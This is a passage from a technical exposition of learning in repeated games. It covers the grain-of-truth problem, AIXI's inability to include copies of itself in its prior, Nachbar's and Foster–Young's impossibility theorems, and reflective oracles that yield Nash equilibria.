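Then, for any ε above zero, with probability 1, the players' behaviour after some round is ε-close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This means that every event in the rest of the game has nearly the same probability under the players' actual behaviour as under the equilibrium.

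The independence condition matters only with three or more players. It rules out, for example, player 1 believing that players 2 and 3 coordinate using a secret coin.

Mathematicians call the last condition absolute continuity, and a grain of truth implies it. If player 1 gives prior weight 1/100 to player 2's actual policy, player 1 assigns every event at least 1/100 of its true probability. A two-player version that Kalai and Lehrer circulated in 1991 assumes a grain of truth instead.

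Absolute continuity is a slightly weaker condition. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin before each round, cooperates until it lands heads, and then defects for ever. Player 1 believes that the chance of heads is 3/4. The true probability that the defection starts in round $t$ is $2^{-t}$, but player 1 puts it at $3 \cdot 4^{-t}$. The ratio of the true probability to player 1's grows without limit, so player 1's beliefs contain no fixed fraction of the truth. Absolute continuity still holds, because those beliefs give positive probability to every round in which the defection can start. With probability 1, player 2 eventually starts to defect, and player 1's forecasts are wrong until then and right afterwards.

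The condition fails if player 2 instead tosses the coin in every round forever and player 1 is sure that the chance of heads is 3/4. The long-run fraction of heads is 1/2 with probability 1, but player 1 assigns that event probability 0.

### From correct forecasts to equilibrium play

The proof begins with Blackwell and Dubins's result, which also underlies on-policy value convergence. Under absolute continuity, each player's forecast of the entire future merges with the truth. The forecast must be accurate beyond the next round, because a player considering a different move has to weigh its effects over many rounds.

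At this stage every player is choosing a best response to beliefs that are nearly right about how the game will go. The beliefs may still be badly wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes. For example, player 1 may never defect because it expects player 2 to punish defection, when player 2 would in fact ignore it. Kalai and Lehrer handle this by replacing player 2's policy with one that behaves the same along the actual course of play but punishes defection exactly as player 1 expects. They do the same for every other player and every other deviation.

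The new policies produce almost the same play as the old ones, and the other players would now respond to a deviation as the deviating player expected. Each player had already judged deviating to be unprofitable, so nobody can gain more than ε by it, and the new policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. This step requires players to know their own payoffs, since otherwise a player could correctly predict the response to a deviation and still be wrong about what deviating would earn. It also requires them to see each other's moves, because they must notice a deviation before they can respond to it.

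The new policies exist only in the proof, and no player follows them. The theorem therefore concerns the path of play, and the players' real policies may be far from an equilibrium. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3/4 each for mutual cooperation, 1/4 each for mutual defection, and 1 and 0 if only one player defects) and with $\gamma = 0.9$. Player 2 defects in round one and then copies player 1's previous move. Player 1 gives this policy a weight of 0.01 and gives 0.99 to the hypothesis that player 2 always defects. If player 1 tries cooperating, it can expect at most

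$$0.01 \times 0.675 + 0.99 \times 0.225 = 0.2295$$

which is less than the 0.25 it gets by always defecting. So it defects for ever. Player 2 is certain that player 1 will always defect. By its own estimate, defecting in return is the best it can do, and how it would answer a cooperative move makes no difference, since it gives such a move no chance.

Every condition of the theorem holds here. Both players predict the play perfectly, and two players who always defect are in equilibrium, as the theorem implies. Player 1 could raise its value from 0.25 to 0.675 by starting to cooperate, but it never learns this because both of its hypotheses predict the defections it sees. So even with a grain of truth, the earnings claim can fail, and so can the equilibrium claim if it refers to the players' actual policies.

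### Cooperating until a chosen round

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the theorem with a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues both use the same class. Let $g_t$ be the policy that cooperates for $t$ rounds, or until either player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. Then $g_0$ always defects, and $g_\infty$ cooperates until someone defects, a policy game theorists call the grim trigger.

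Although tit-for-tat forgives and $g_\infty$ doesn't, a player compares the same two values against either one, 3/4 for cooperating for ever and $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\gamma$ for defecting for ever. Cooperating is therefore better if $\gamma > 1/3$, and the two are tied at $\gamma = 1/3$.

A player who doesn't know which $g_t$ it faces has to guess when the other will stop cooperating, and would like to defect one round before that. Suppose nobody has defected yet. Compare defecting now with cooperating now and defecting in the next round. Waiting costs 1/4 in this round, whatever the other player does. It gains 3/4 in the next round if the other player is still cooperating then, and nothing otherwise. If $P$ is the probability that the other player would cooperate in both rounds, waiting is better whenever

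$$\gamma \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot P > \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > \frac{1}{3\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 0.37. Below it, the player may still prefer to cooperate if the cooperation has a fair chance of lasting a long time.

Whatever the player's prior over the class, its best response is also in the class. Once anyone has defected, every hypothesis predicts defection forever, so the player defects forever too. Until then, the player only has to decide in each round whether to keep cooperating, so its best response is to cooperate up to some round and defect afterwards, which is one of the $g_t$. If both priors give positive weight to every member of the class, both players therefore have a grain of truth.

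For example, let both players give weight 1/2 to $g_\infty$, 1/4 to $g_0$, 1/8 to $g_1$, 1/16 to $g_2$ and so on. Before round one, $P$ is 1 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.625, which is above 0.37, so both cooperate. Their cooperation rules out $g_0$ and raises the weight of $g_\infty$ to 2/3. This weight is 4/5 after two rounds and 1024/1025 after ten, and both players cooperate forever.

A more pessimistic player 1 might give weight 0.95 to $g_5$ and 0.05 to $g_\infty$. In round five, defecting has an expected value of 0.325, compared with at most 0.303 for cooperating another round. So player 1 cooperates for four rounds and then defects, which makes its policy $g_4$. Player 2 had given $g_4$ a weight of 1/64, so its prior also has a grain of truth. From round six both defect for ever and earn 1/4 a round, and this too is an equilibrium. Player 2 would have cooperated for ever, but player 1 never learns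 that, because $g_5$ and $g_\infty$ both predict everything that happens from round six on and their weights stay at 0.95 and 0.05.

### Adding tit-for-tat

As Leike and colleagues point out, the class loses this property if one adds tit-for-tat to it. Suppose agent 1 gives weight 4/5 to the hypothesis that agent 2 always defects and 1/5 to tit-for-tat, again at $\gamma = 0.9$. (It could spread a very small weight over the rest of the class without changing the result.) The opponent's move in round one will show which of the two hypotheses is true. The plans worth considering are these:

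| Agent 1's plan | Value if agent 2 always defects | Value against tit-for-tat | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for ever | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Cooperate first, and go on only if agent 2 cooperated | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Defect first, then cooperate for ever if agent 2 cooperated | 0.25 | 0.7075 | 0.3415 |

The last plan is the best. Against tit-for-tat it produces this history:

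| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | defects |
| 3 and later | cooperates | cooperates |

In round two, agent 1 accepts a reward of 0 to restart cooperation. No policy in the class does this, because each $g_t$ that defects in round one keeps defecting, and tit-for-tat cooperates in round one.

The outcome depends on agent 1's opponent. Suppose agent 2 is also a Bayesian agent, with a prior over the enlarged class that is optimistic enough for agent 2 to cooperate in round one. Agent 1 defects in that round, which leaves agent 2 with only the hypothesis that agent 1 always defects. Agent 2 therefore gives probability 0 to agent 1 cooperating in round two. When agent 1 does cooperate, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, so agent 2 has no beliefs to continue with.

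But if both players start with agent 1's prior, both defect in round one. Each concludes that the other always defects, and both defect from then on. Neither player's policy is in the class, but a missing policy causes problems only if the play reveals that it is missing. Here it does not, because each player had given a probability of 4/5 to exactly the course that the game takes. Absolute continuity therefore holds, and the play is that of an equilibrium.

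Adding agent 1's policy to the class might not be enough, because the players would then have more hypotheses to respond to, and some of the new best responses might again lie outside the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a class that is large enough to be interesting and contains the best responses to its own priors. Hutter listed it as question 5j among his open problems in 2009.

Wyeth and colleagues define the goal as two conditions on a class of policies and a class of games. For every game in the one class, and whichever policies in the other class the other players follow, each player's beliefs must satisfy absolute continuity, and the class of policies must contain a best response to those beliefs. A stronger version, needed when the players don't know the game, requires each player to give positive weight to its true subjective environment.

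The problem would be trivial if the class could be small, because it could then contain only the policies in one Nash equilibrium, and the players would have nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many policies. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that some natural requirements on such classes conflict. Leike and colleagues later found a large class that works, using programs that can consult a reflective oracle.

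### Why AIXI leaves out its own copy

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI's class of environments to contain every lower semicomputable environment. A program for such an environment has to produce lower estimates that rise towards the probability of a percept, but it doesn't have to output the probability itself. The class includes all computable environments.

Suppose AIXI plays matching pennies against an exact copy of itself, with a fixed rule for breaking ties between actions, and suppose the copy's behaviour is an environment in this class. After any history, the copy shows one side with certainty, so a program could predict its next move by waiting until the lower estimate for one side rose above 1/2. The program could then make the copy lose every round. But such a computable evader cannot exist, because no program can hold AIXI's reward at 0 for ever.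 So the copy's behaviour is not in the class, and AIXI has no grain of truth about an opponent exactly like itself.

Adding more powerful hypotheses to the prior still leaves out the agent's equals. If the programs in the class may consult an oracle for the halting problem, the agent that is optimal for the larger mixture needs more than that oracle, by the same argument. The agent is always more powerful than its own hypotheses, which is why Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

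How far above depends on the definition. Leike and Hutter sort problems by the oracles that a program would need to solve them. Just above the computable problems come the limit-computable ones, where a program keeps revising its answer and the answers converge to the right one, without any signal of when they are close. An ordinary computer can approximate nothing beyond that level, and Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of a perfect agent should not lie beyond it, since it would then be useless as a guide to practical work. For agents that discount rewards over an infinite future, they prove the following:

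| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| One that knows its computable environment | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | not computable; limit-computable with a halting oracle | limit-computable but not computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

The negative results for AIXI hold for particular choices of the universal Turing machine.

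The two versions of AIXI differ in how they treat programs that stop producing percepts. The iterative definition of value considers only futures in which the percepts never stop, but no amount of observation can confirm that a program will keep producing them forever. The recursive definition avoids this problem by building up the value one step at a time.

Ties are a further difficulty in computing an exact optimum. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program's estimates may forever alternate between putting one and the other slightly ahead, so its choice never settles. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can keep its current choice until the other action is clearly ahead. With this allowance and the recursive definition, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable version of AIXI.

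Since the copy is outside the class, AIXI's prior has no grain of truth to guarantee the absolute continuity that Kalai and Lehrer's result requires. Their result also assumes that players know their own payoffs, which AIXI has to learn. Two AIXIs may still predict each other well and reach an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two exact copies with the same percepts always make the same move. AIXI's class contains a simple environment in which the other player always makes the same move as AIXI, and this environment fits everything that happens. If its program is 30 bits long, AIXI's forecasts have a total log loss of at most 30 bits over the infinite game, so they converge even though the prior gives the real opponent no weight.

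### Simple opponents that no program can answer perfectly

In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore described a related obstacle. He modelled rational players as Turing machines and argued that no machine can correctly predict every other machine and respond in the best way. Part of the difficulty is a regress that Wyeth and colleagues also describe. If player 1 decides by running player 2's program, and player 2 decides by running player 1's, neither ever moves.

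Letting only one side reason about the other may not avoid this problem. Suppose agent 2 is an ordinary program that never simulates anyone, and agent 1 knows that program completely, so agent 1 has nothing to learn and only has to find a best response. Vicki Knoblauch showed in 1994 that this can still be impossible for a program in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) reports her result that some computable policies have a best response but no computable best response. Her version defines the payoff as the long-run average of the rewards, without discounting.

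A simple construction shows how this can happen. Suppose all programs are numbered and each is run on its own number. Let $A$ be the set of numbers whose programs halt and print 0, and $B$ the set of numbers whose programs halt and print something else. No program that always halts can answer "A" for every number in $A$ and "B" for every number in $B$, even if any answer is allowed for the remaining numbers, whose programs never halt. Suppose a program that always halts prints 1 for "A" and 0 for "B", and is run on its own number. If it prints 1, its number is in $B$, and if it prints 0, its number is in $A$, so it is wrong either way.

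Agent 2 tests agent 1 on this. It starts by cooperating and requires agent 1 to cooperate in every round except rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In round $2^n$, it treats agent 1's move as an answer about the number $n$, with cooperation meaning "A" and defection meaning "B". Agent 2 doesn't know the right answer either, but it runs each program a little further in every round and defects forever as soon as it finds that an earlier answer was wrong. Each of its moves takes only a finite computation.

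If agent 1 answers every question correctly, its average reward is 3/4, the highest possible, because the quiz rounds become so rare that they don't affect the average. But a program that always answered correctly would separate $A$ from $B$, so every computable agent 1 eventually makes a mistake, and agent 2 eventually discovers it. From then on, agent 1 averages at most 1/4. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang strengthened Knoblauch's result with an opponent that computes its moves in polynomial time, yet no computable response to it is eventually close to the best.

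Dargaj and Simonsen determine which games have computable policies without computable best responses when the payoff is the long-run average. These are exactly the games in which at least one player can get more than its minmax payoff in some outcome. A player's minmax payoff is the most it can get in one round if the other player picks the least favourable move and the player replies to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1/4 and the highest payoff is 1. In matching pennies both are 1, so every computable opponent has a computable best response, which is to run the opponent's program and show the winning side, as the evader does.

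If players discount future rewards, the quiz would need a different design, because a player may prefer a small gain now to avoiding a punishment a million rounds away. Nachbar and Zame (1996) found such a design in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*. They proved that in a large class of discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable policies have no computable best response.

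Nachbar and Zame were responding to economists who had modelled limited rationality with finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Every policy that an automaton can follow has a best response that some automaton can follow, but Nachbar and Zame observe that there may be no automaton that can work out which response that is. A Turing machine can always work it out, so using Turing machines seemed the natural remedy. Nachbar and Zame's theorem shows that this remedy fails, because a policy that a Turing machine can follow may have no best response that any Turing machine can follow.

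Under discounting, the obstacle disappears if agent 1 accepts slightly less than the best. At $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the next 44 rounds carries less than 1% of the total weight. A program that knows agent 2's program can try every sequence of moves for 44 rounds and choose the best, which falls short of a perfect plan by less than 0.01. This fits Leike and Hutter's result that an agent in a known computable environment has a computable policy within ε of the best. But accepting slightly less than the best does not bring a copy of AIXI into the class. Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines, no program can compute even a policy within ε of the best in AIXI's mixture.

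## Why two rational learners cannot easily predict each other

AIXI's prior leaves out a copy of AIXI because no program can compute what AIXI does. Game theorists found a similar problem even in players who consider only a few simple policies. Kalai and Lehrer had proved that players whose priors contain a grain of truth learn to predict each other. Theorems by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young show how hard it is for players to start with such priors in games like matching pennies.

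### Three policies for matching pennies

Nachbar illustrates the problem with a class of three policies: toss a fair coin in every round, always show heads, and always show tails. An opponent who gave weight to all three would learn to predict an agent that followed any one of them. But a best response has to react to the opponent's moves, and none of these policies reacts to them.

Suppose that both agents give the three policies prior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If both play best responses, with agent 1 again trying to match, the game can go like this:

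| Round | Agent 1's probability that agent 2 shows heads | Agent 1 shows | Agent 2's probability that agent 1 shows heads | Agent 2 shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | heads | 0.55 | tails | agent 2 |
| 2 | 0.28 | tails | 0.77 | tails | agent 1 |
| 3 | 0.19 | tails | 0.50 | tails | agent 1 |

After round two, agent 2 has seen agent 1 show both heads and tails, so it is certain that agent 1 is tossing a coin. It therefore rates its own two options equally. If it breaks the tie by always showing tails, it loses every round from then on, while expecting to win half of them. This play is far from the game's only equilibrium, in which both agents toss fair coins.

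### Nachbar's theorem

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2005) generalises Nachbar's 1997 theorem. The generalised theorem concerns a class of policies for each player, which one can think of as the policies the other player considers possible.

The theorem requires that neither player have a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant. If the game meets no further condition, the theorem covers only players who care little about the future.

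For players with any level of patience, the game must meet a stricter condition: each player's pure maxmin payoff must be below its minmax payoff. The pure maxmin is the most a player can guarantee itself with one fixed action. In matching pennies it is 0, since either side of the coin may lose. The minmax is defined as in Dargaj and Simonsen's theorem, except that the opponent may now randomise, which lowers it from 1 to 1/2 in that game.

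In such a game, whatever the players believe, the classes cannot have all four of these properties:

1. **Learnability.** If both players follow policies in their classes, each player's forecasts of the other's next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
2. **Caution and symmetry.** If a policy is in one player's class, the other player's class contains the simple variants of it, such as the policy that always shows the opposite side.
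3. **Purity.** For every policy in a class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.
4. **Consistency.** For every ε above zero, each player's class contains a policy that is within ε of the best by that player's own beliefs, after every history that the player thinks it could reach.

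To see the contradiction in matching pennies, take $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose that all four hold.

1. By consistency, agent 1's class contains a policy $\pi$ that is always within 0.01 of the best.
2. By purity, the class also contains a deterministic policy $s$ that takes only actions to which $\pi$ gives a probability above, say, 0.4. If one of these actions were much worse than the best, $\pi$ would lose too much by taking it so often. Nachbar shows that $s$ falls short of the best by at most $0.01 / (0.1 \times 0.4) = 0.25$.
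3. By caution and symmetry, agent 2's class contains a policy $s'$ that shows the opposite side to $s$ after every history.
4. By learnability, if agent 1 followed $s$ and agent 2 followed $s'$, agent 1 would come to forecast agent 2's moves almost perfectly for many rounds ahead. It would then expect almost no reward from continuing with $s$.
5. Tossing a coin is worth 1/2 whatever agent 1 believes. So $s$ would fall short by almost 1/2, which contradicts the limit of 0.25.

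Nachbar calls $s'$ the "evil twin" of $s$. Unlike the evader in the earlier games, $s'$ does not have to be actually played. The argument assumes only that agent 1 could learn to predict $s'$ if the opponent played it, because then, after some histories that agent 1 considers possible, it would do better to drop $s$.

The class of three policies has the first three properties but not consistency. A class containing only the coin toss, which leaves the players nothing to learn, is learnable and consistent but lacks purity.

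If the players' best responses lie outside the classes, learnability no longer guarantees anything about how the actual game will go. As Nachbar notes, this means the players might fail to predict each other, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

### Why a larger class does not help

Nachbar shows that adding the missing best responses doesn't solve the problem for any class defined by a standard limit on complexity, such as how many rounds a policy can remember. Such a class satisfies caution, symmetry and purity, because flipping a policy's moves or making it deterministic doesn't make it noticeably more complicated. So if the class is learnable, some player's best response must exceed that limit.

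One example is the class of policies that show heads with a fixed probability in every round. Certain priors over this class lead to fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player assumes that the opponent's next move will follow the frequencies of its past moves. The best response has to count the opponent's past moves, which no policy in the class can do. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

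For instance, agent 1 might start as if it had seen agent 2 show heads 1.5 times and tails 2 times, while agent 2 starts as if it had seen agent 1 show heads 2 times and tails 1.5 times. Each agent then responds to the side it has counted more often.

| Rounds | Agent 1 shows | Agent 2 shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | tails | agent 1 |
| 2–3 | tails | heads | agent 2 |
| 4–6 | heads | heads | agent 1 |
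| 7–10 | heads | tails | agent 2 |
| 11–15 | tails | tails | agent 1 |

The cycle continues, and each run is one round longer than the last. Over time, each of the four combinations takes up about a quarter of the rounds, as if both agents were tossing coins, and each agent's forecast approaches 1/2. But every move is deterministic, and an observer could soon predict most of them.

In matching pennies, average behaviour matches the equilibrium even though neither player learns to predict the other. Some game theorists are content with this, which is reasonable for that game but not in general. Nachbar notes that Lloyd Shapley found games with more than two actions in which even the frequencies of play do not settle down.

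The same thing happens with more powerful classes. The class of all policies that programs can follow, including programs that toss coins, is still countable, so some prior makes the whole class learnable. The theorem then implies that no program can compute a policy that stays within a small enough ε of the best in matching pennies.

A universal prior over opponents is of this kind. Because it includes every computable opponent, the agent can learn to predict any of them, but no program can compute the agent's own best response. Unlike Leike and Hutter's negative results about AIXI, Nachbar's argument doesn't depend on how the prior distributes its weight. As before, giving the hypotheses access to an oracle doesn't help, as long as the class still contains the flipped and deterministic versions of its policies.

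Nachbar shows that no beliefs can satisfy a strong version of the plausible principle that a rational player should at least consider it possible that its opponent reasons as it does. In a game where both players do badly if they choose the same action, a player whose opponent follows exactly the same deterministic policy does badly in every round. If the player's beliefs allow it to learn this, the policy isn't a best response to those beliefs. This is true of every deterministic policy, but some deterministic policy is always a best response, so Nachbar concludes that "some degree of naiveté is unavoidable."

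### Which property to give up

The main dispute is over what players must be able to learn. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar demands too much, because players need to learn only the play that results when both choose well given their own beliefs. In a coordination game, for example, both players gain if they choose the same action and get nothing otherwise. An evil twin that always chooses a different action from its opponent therefore hurts both players equally. An optimising player would not knowingly continue with such a policy, so its opponent doesn't need to be able to learn it.

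With this weaker requirement, Norman finds coordination games in which all the properties hold at once. In one of these games, each player knows that the other remembers at most a fixed number of past rounds, and each spreads its prior evenly over all such policies. If the memory limit is high enough, some near-best policies lead both players to settle on the same action and predict each other correctly. The players must know the limit, because otherwise an opponent could always do something new later.

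Norman's proof constructs suitable policies, so it shows only that such learning is possible. With Nachbar's class of three policies, players can fail to coordinate even in a coordination game. This happens if they choose different actions in round one and each then copies the other's first move forever.

Norman's reply doesn't work for matching pennies, because in that game the evil twin does what agent 2 wants, which is to win. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius" and proves that the impossibility result still holds for players who are not too patient. It also holds at any level of patience if all the near-best policies randomise after every history.

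One objection to purity is that real players make slips, so none of their policies is fully deterministic. Nachbar answers that small slips make no difference, because the evil twin wins by a wide margin. He requires purity because a randomising policy is more complicated than some deterministic version of it, and a player who considers the complicated policy should also consider the simple one. Wyeth and colleagues reject purity. They use a class of policies with access to a reflective oracle, and some randomising policies in that class have no such deterministic version.

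Nachbar has doubts about caution and symmetry. His definitions ignore the rewards, and he accepts that a prudent player might use the rewards to exclude some opposing policies. But he knows of no convincing theory of which policies to exclude. Without one, leaving out the evil twin looks like assuming part of the equilibrium in advance. It would also be strange for a player to take a program seriously but dismiss the same program with its output flipped.

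Few real players optimise perfectly, as consistency requires, but Nachbar's later paper shows that the theorem still holds when players both randomise and settle for a nearly optimal policy. A player can still avoid the theorem by choosing a policy that looks nearly optimal before the game starts, without requiring it to stay that way. But the player would then have to ignore what it learns. For example, it would keep showing heads after realising that the opponent always shows tails.

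### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's theorem leaves open the possibility that some unusual prior would let the players predict each other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, allow the players any beliefs at all, and add uncertainty about rewards instead. Their premises are:

1. Before the game, a random draw from a continuous distribution shifts every reward of each player by a small amount. The players know the distribution but see only their own rewards.
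2. Without these shifts, one player's gain would be the other's loss, and in every equilibrium both players would give every action positive probability.
3. Each player chooses exactly what is best by its own forecasts, with any degree of patience.
4. The players base their forecasts only on the moves they have seen.

If the shifts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. Here, a player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

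Foster and Young motivate the shifts with a game of matching pennies played for snacks. The loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall, and neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose the draw leaves agent 1 with these rewards:

| | Agent 2: heads | Agent 2: tails |
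|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: heads | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Agent 1: tails | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Agent 1 is indifferent between heads and tails only if it gives agent 2's heads a probability of exactly 88/181, or about 0.486. Its forecast depends on the history, and after ten rounds there are only $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories. Even over all rounds, the possible forecasts form a countable set, so a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of making any of them produce an exact tie.

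So both agents show one side with certainty in every round. If both forecast well, agent 1 will match agent 2's move and agent 2 will avoid matching agent 1's, but these can't both happen. Whoever loses the round must have given the opponent's actual move a probability of roughly 1/2 or less. Foster and Young credit James Jordan with first using this kind of argument, in 1993, to show that short-sighted players cannot learn equilibria that require randomising.

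Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might follow predictable patterns for the sake of later rewards. Suppose both agents can forecast well for a long stretch. Their rewards add up to about 1 in each round, and each can secure about 1/2 by tossing a coin, so neither can expect much more than 1/2. If agent 2 were almost certain of agent 1's next move, it could win that round and then toss coins, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ is worth about $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. That is more than agent 2 can expect, so agent 1 must be randomising, and by the same argument so must agent 2.

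Foster and Young repeat this argument to show that both players must randomise for many rounds in a row, whatever happens in them. Agent 1 is then indifferent between showing heads in all of these rounds and showing tails in all of them. But raising both of its rewards for heads by the same tiny amount would make heads better. So, with everything else fixed, at most one size of shift produces a tie, and the probability of drawing exactly that size is zero.

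The theorem applies to universal-prior agents that know the rules and their own rewards, no matter how many hypotheses they consider. In almost every slightly shifted version of matching pennies, the agents don't learn to predict each other, and their play doesn't approach an equilibrium. At least one of them must also keep earning less than it could, because otherwise their play would approach an equilibrium.

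Jordan and Yaw Nyarko obtained positive results for players whose rewards are private but who share suitable beliefs about how those rewards were drawn. Such a player might correctly forecast that half of all opponents with a given history would show heads, even though each opponent would be certain of its own move. Nachbar considers this the right standard for prediction when rewards are private. Foster and Young accept that such beliefs approach the set of equilibria, but object that they are still wrong about almost every individual opponent. This error matters to an agent that faces one opponent for a very long time.

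The assumption that players optimise exactly is easier to challenge. If players sometimes choose a slightly suboptimal action, with a probability that changes smoothly with the difference in value, they can randomise without an exact tie. Norman reports that fictitious play with this kind of randomness approaches an approximate equilibrium in repeated matching pennies. He also describes a 2015 result by Yuichi Noguchi, who constructed priors that lead such players towards approximate equilibrium in any finite game with shifted rewards, subject to a condition on complexity.

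Wyeth and colleagues keep exact optimisation but exclude shifts by arbitrary real numbers, so that a reflective oracle can give two actions exactly equal values.

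## Reflective oracles: a prior that includes opponents as capable as the agent

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will print, including programs that consult the oracle. Two players who share an oracle can each find out how likely the other's moves are without simulating the other. A universal prior over all programs that use the oracle includes the players' own policies, so it gives each player a grain of truth about opponents of its own kind.

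*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that can answer questions about programs that call the oracle itself, which a halting oracle cannot do. This is possible because a reflective oracle sometimes answers at random.

### What the oracle must answer

A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$, run on $x$, prints 1 with a probability above $p$. The program may toss coins and may send queries of its own to the same oracle. Let $\lambda_T(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda_T(0 \mid x)$ be the probabilities that it prints 1 and 0. The oracle is reflective if its answers to all queries satisfy two conditions:

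$$\lambda_T(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is } 1, \qquad \lambda_T(0 \mid x) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is } 0$$

Suppose $T$ prints 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.3 and 0 at every threshold above it. At exactly 0.3, it may give either answer or randomize between them with any probability. Random answers are independent, even when the same question is repeated.

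Some programs run forever without printing anything. If $T$ prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the conditions determine the oracle's answers only for probabilities below 0.3 and above 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues require the oracle to pick a single cutoff in between, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. With a cutoff of 0.4, the oracle in effect completes $T$'s probabilities so that they add up to 1, treating $T$ as a program that prints 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

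A program can find any cutoff by repeated halving. It queries the oracle at the threshold 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries locate the cutoff to within about a thousandth. The program never has to run $T$, so two players can reason about each other without an endless regress.

### An evader with the same oracle

Let $T$ be a program that queries the oracle about whether $T$ prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints the opposite of the answer. Such a program exists because a standard construction gives a program access to its own code. If the oracle returns 1 with probability $r$, then $T$ prints 1 with probability $1 - r$.

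| $r$ | Probability that $T$ prints 1 | Probability with which the oracle must answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | below 1/2 | 0 |
| below 1/2 | above 1/2 | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | exactly 1/2 | any |

Only the last row is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers 1 to this query with probability 0.5. If $T$'s query used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

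An evading opponent in matching pennies is in a similar position. Suppose agent 1, who wants to match, asks the oracle whether agent 2 shows heads with probability above 1/2. Agent 1 shows heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. Agent 2 asks the same question about agent 1, but shows tails if the answer is 1 and heads if it is 0. If agent 2 showed heads with probability above 1/2, agent 1 would certainly show heads, and agent 2 would then certainly show tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to the same kind of contradiction, so agent 2 shows each side with probability exactly 1/2. Agent 1 must do so too, because otherwise agent 2's move would be certain, and the evader therefore wins half the time.

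Copying agent 1's query doesn't help agent 2, because the oracle would give agent 2 an independent random answer. Agent 2 could predict a deterministic agent's move from its decision rule, but here the rule reveals only the probabilities of agent 1's moves. The oracle protects agent 1 only because agent 1 responds to its opponent. An agent that always showed heads would still lose every round.

### Equilibrium in a single round

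For games in general, Fallenstein and colleagues have each agent ask about a comparison program. If the agent's two actions have values $V_H$ and $V_T$ between 0 and 1, the program prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_H - V_T + 1}{2}$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, it is 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and plays the answer. It never runs the comparison program, so its own computation always finishes. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomise.

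An indifferent Bayesian agent still has no reason of its own to choose one proportion of heads over another. The requirement that the oracle's answers be consistent with each other determines the proportion. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails, while agent 2 still earns 1 whenever the sides differ. The only consistent answers make agent 1 show heads half the time and agent 2 show heads a third of the time. Agent 1 then expects to earn 1/3 whichever side it shows, and agent 2 expects to earn 1/2.

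These are the probabilities of the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. They see this as a foundation for game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the world, because each agent treats the others as programs in its environment.

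If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach. Suppose two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With one oracle, both choose A; with another, both choose B; and with a third, each tosses a fair coin and earns 1/2 on average.

### How the class contains its own best responses

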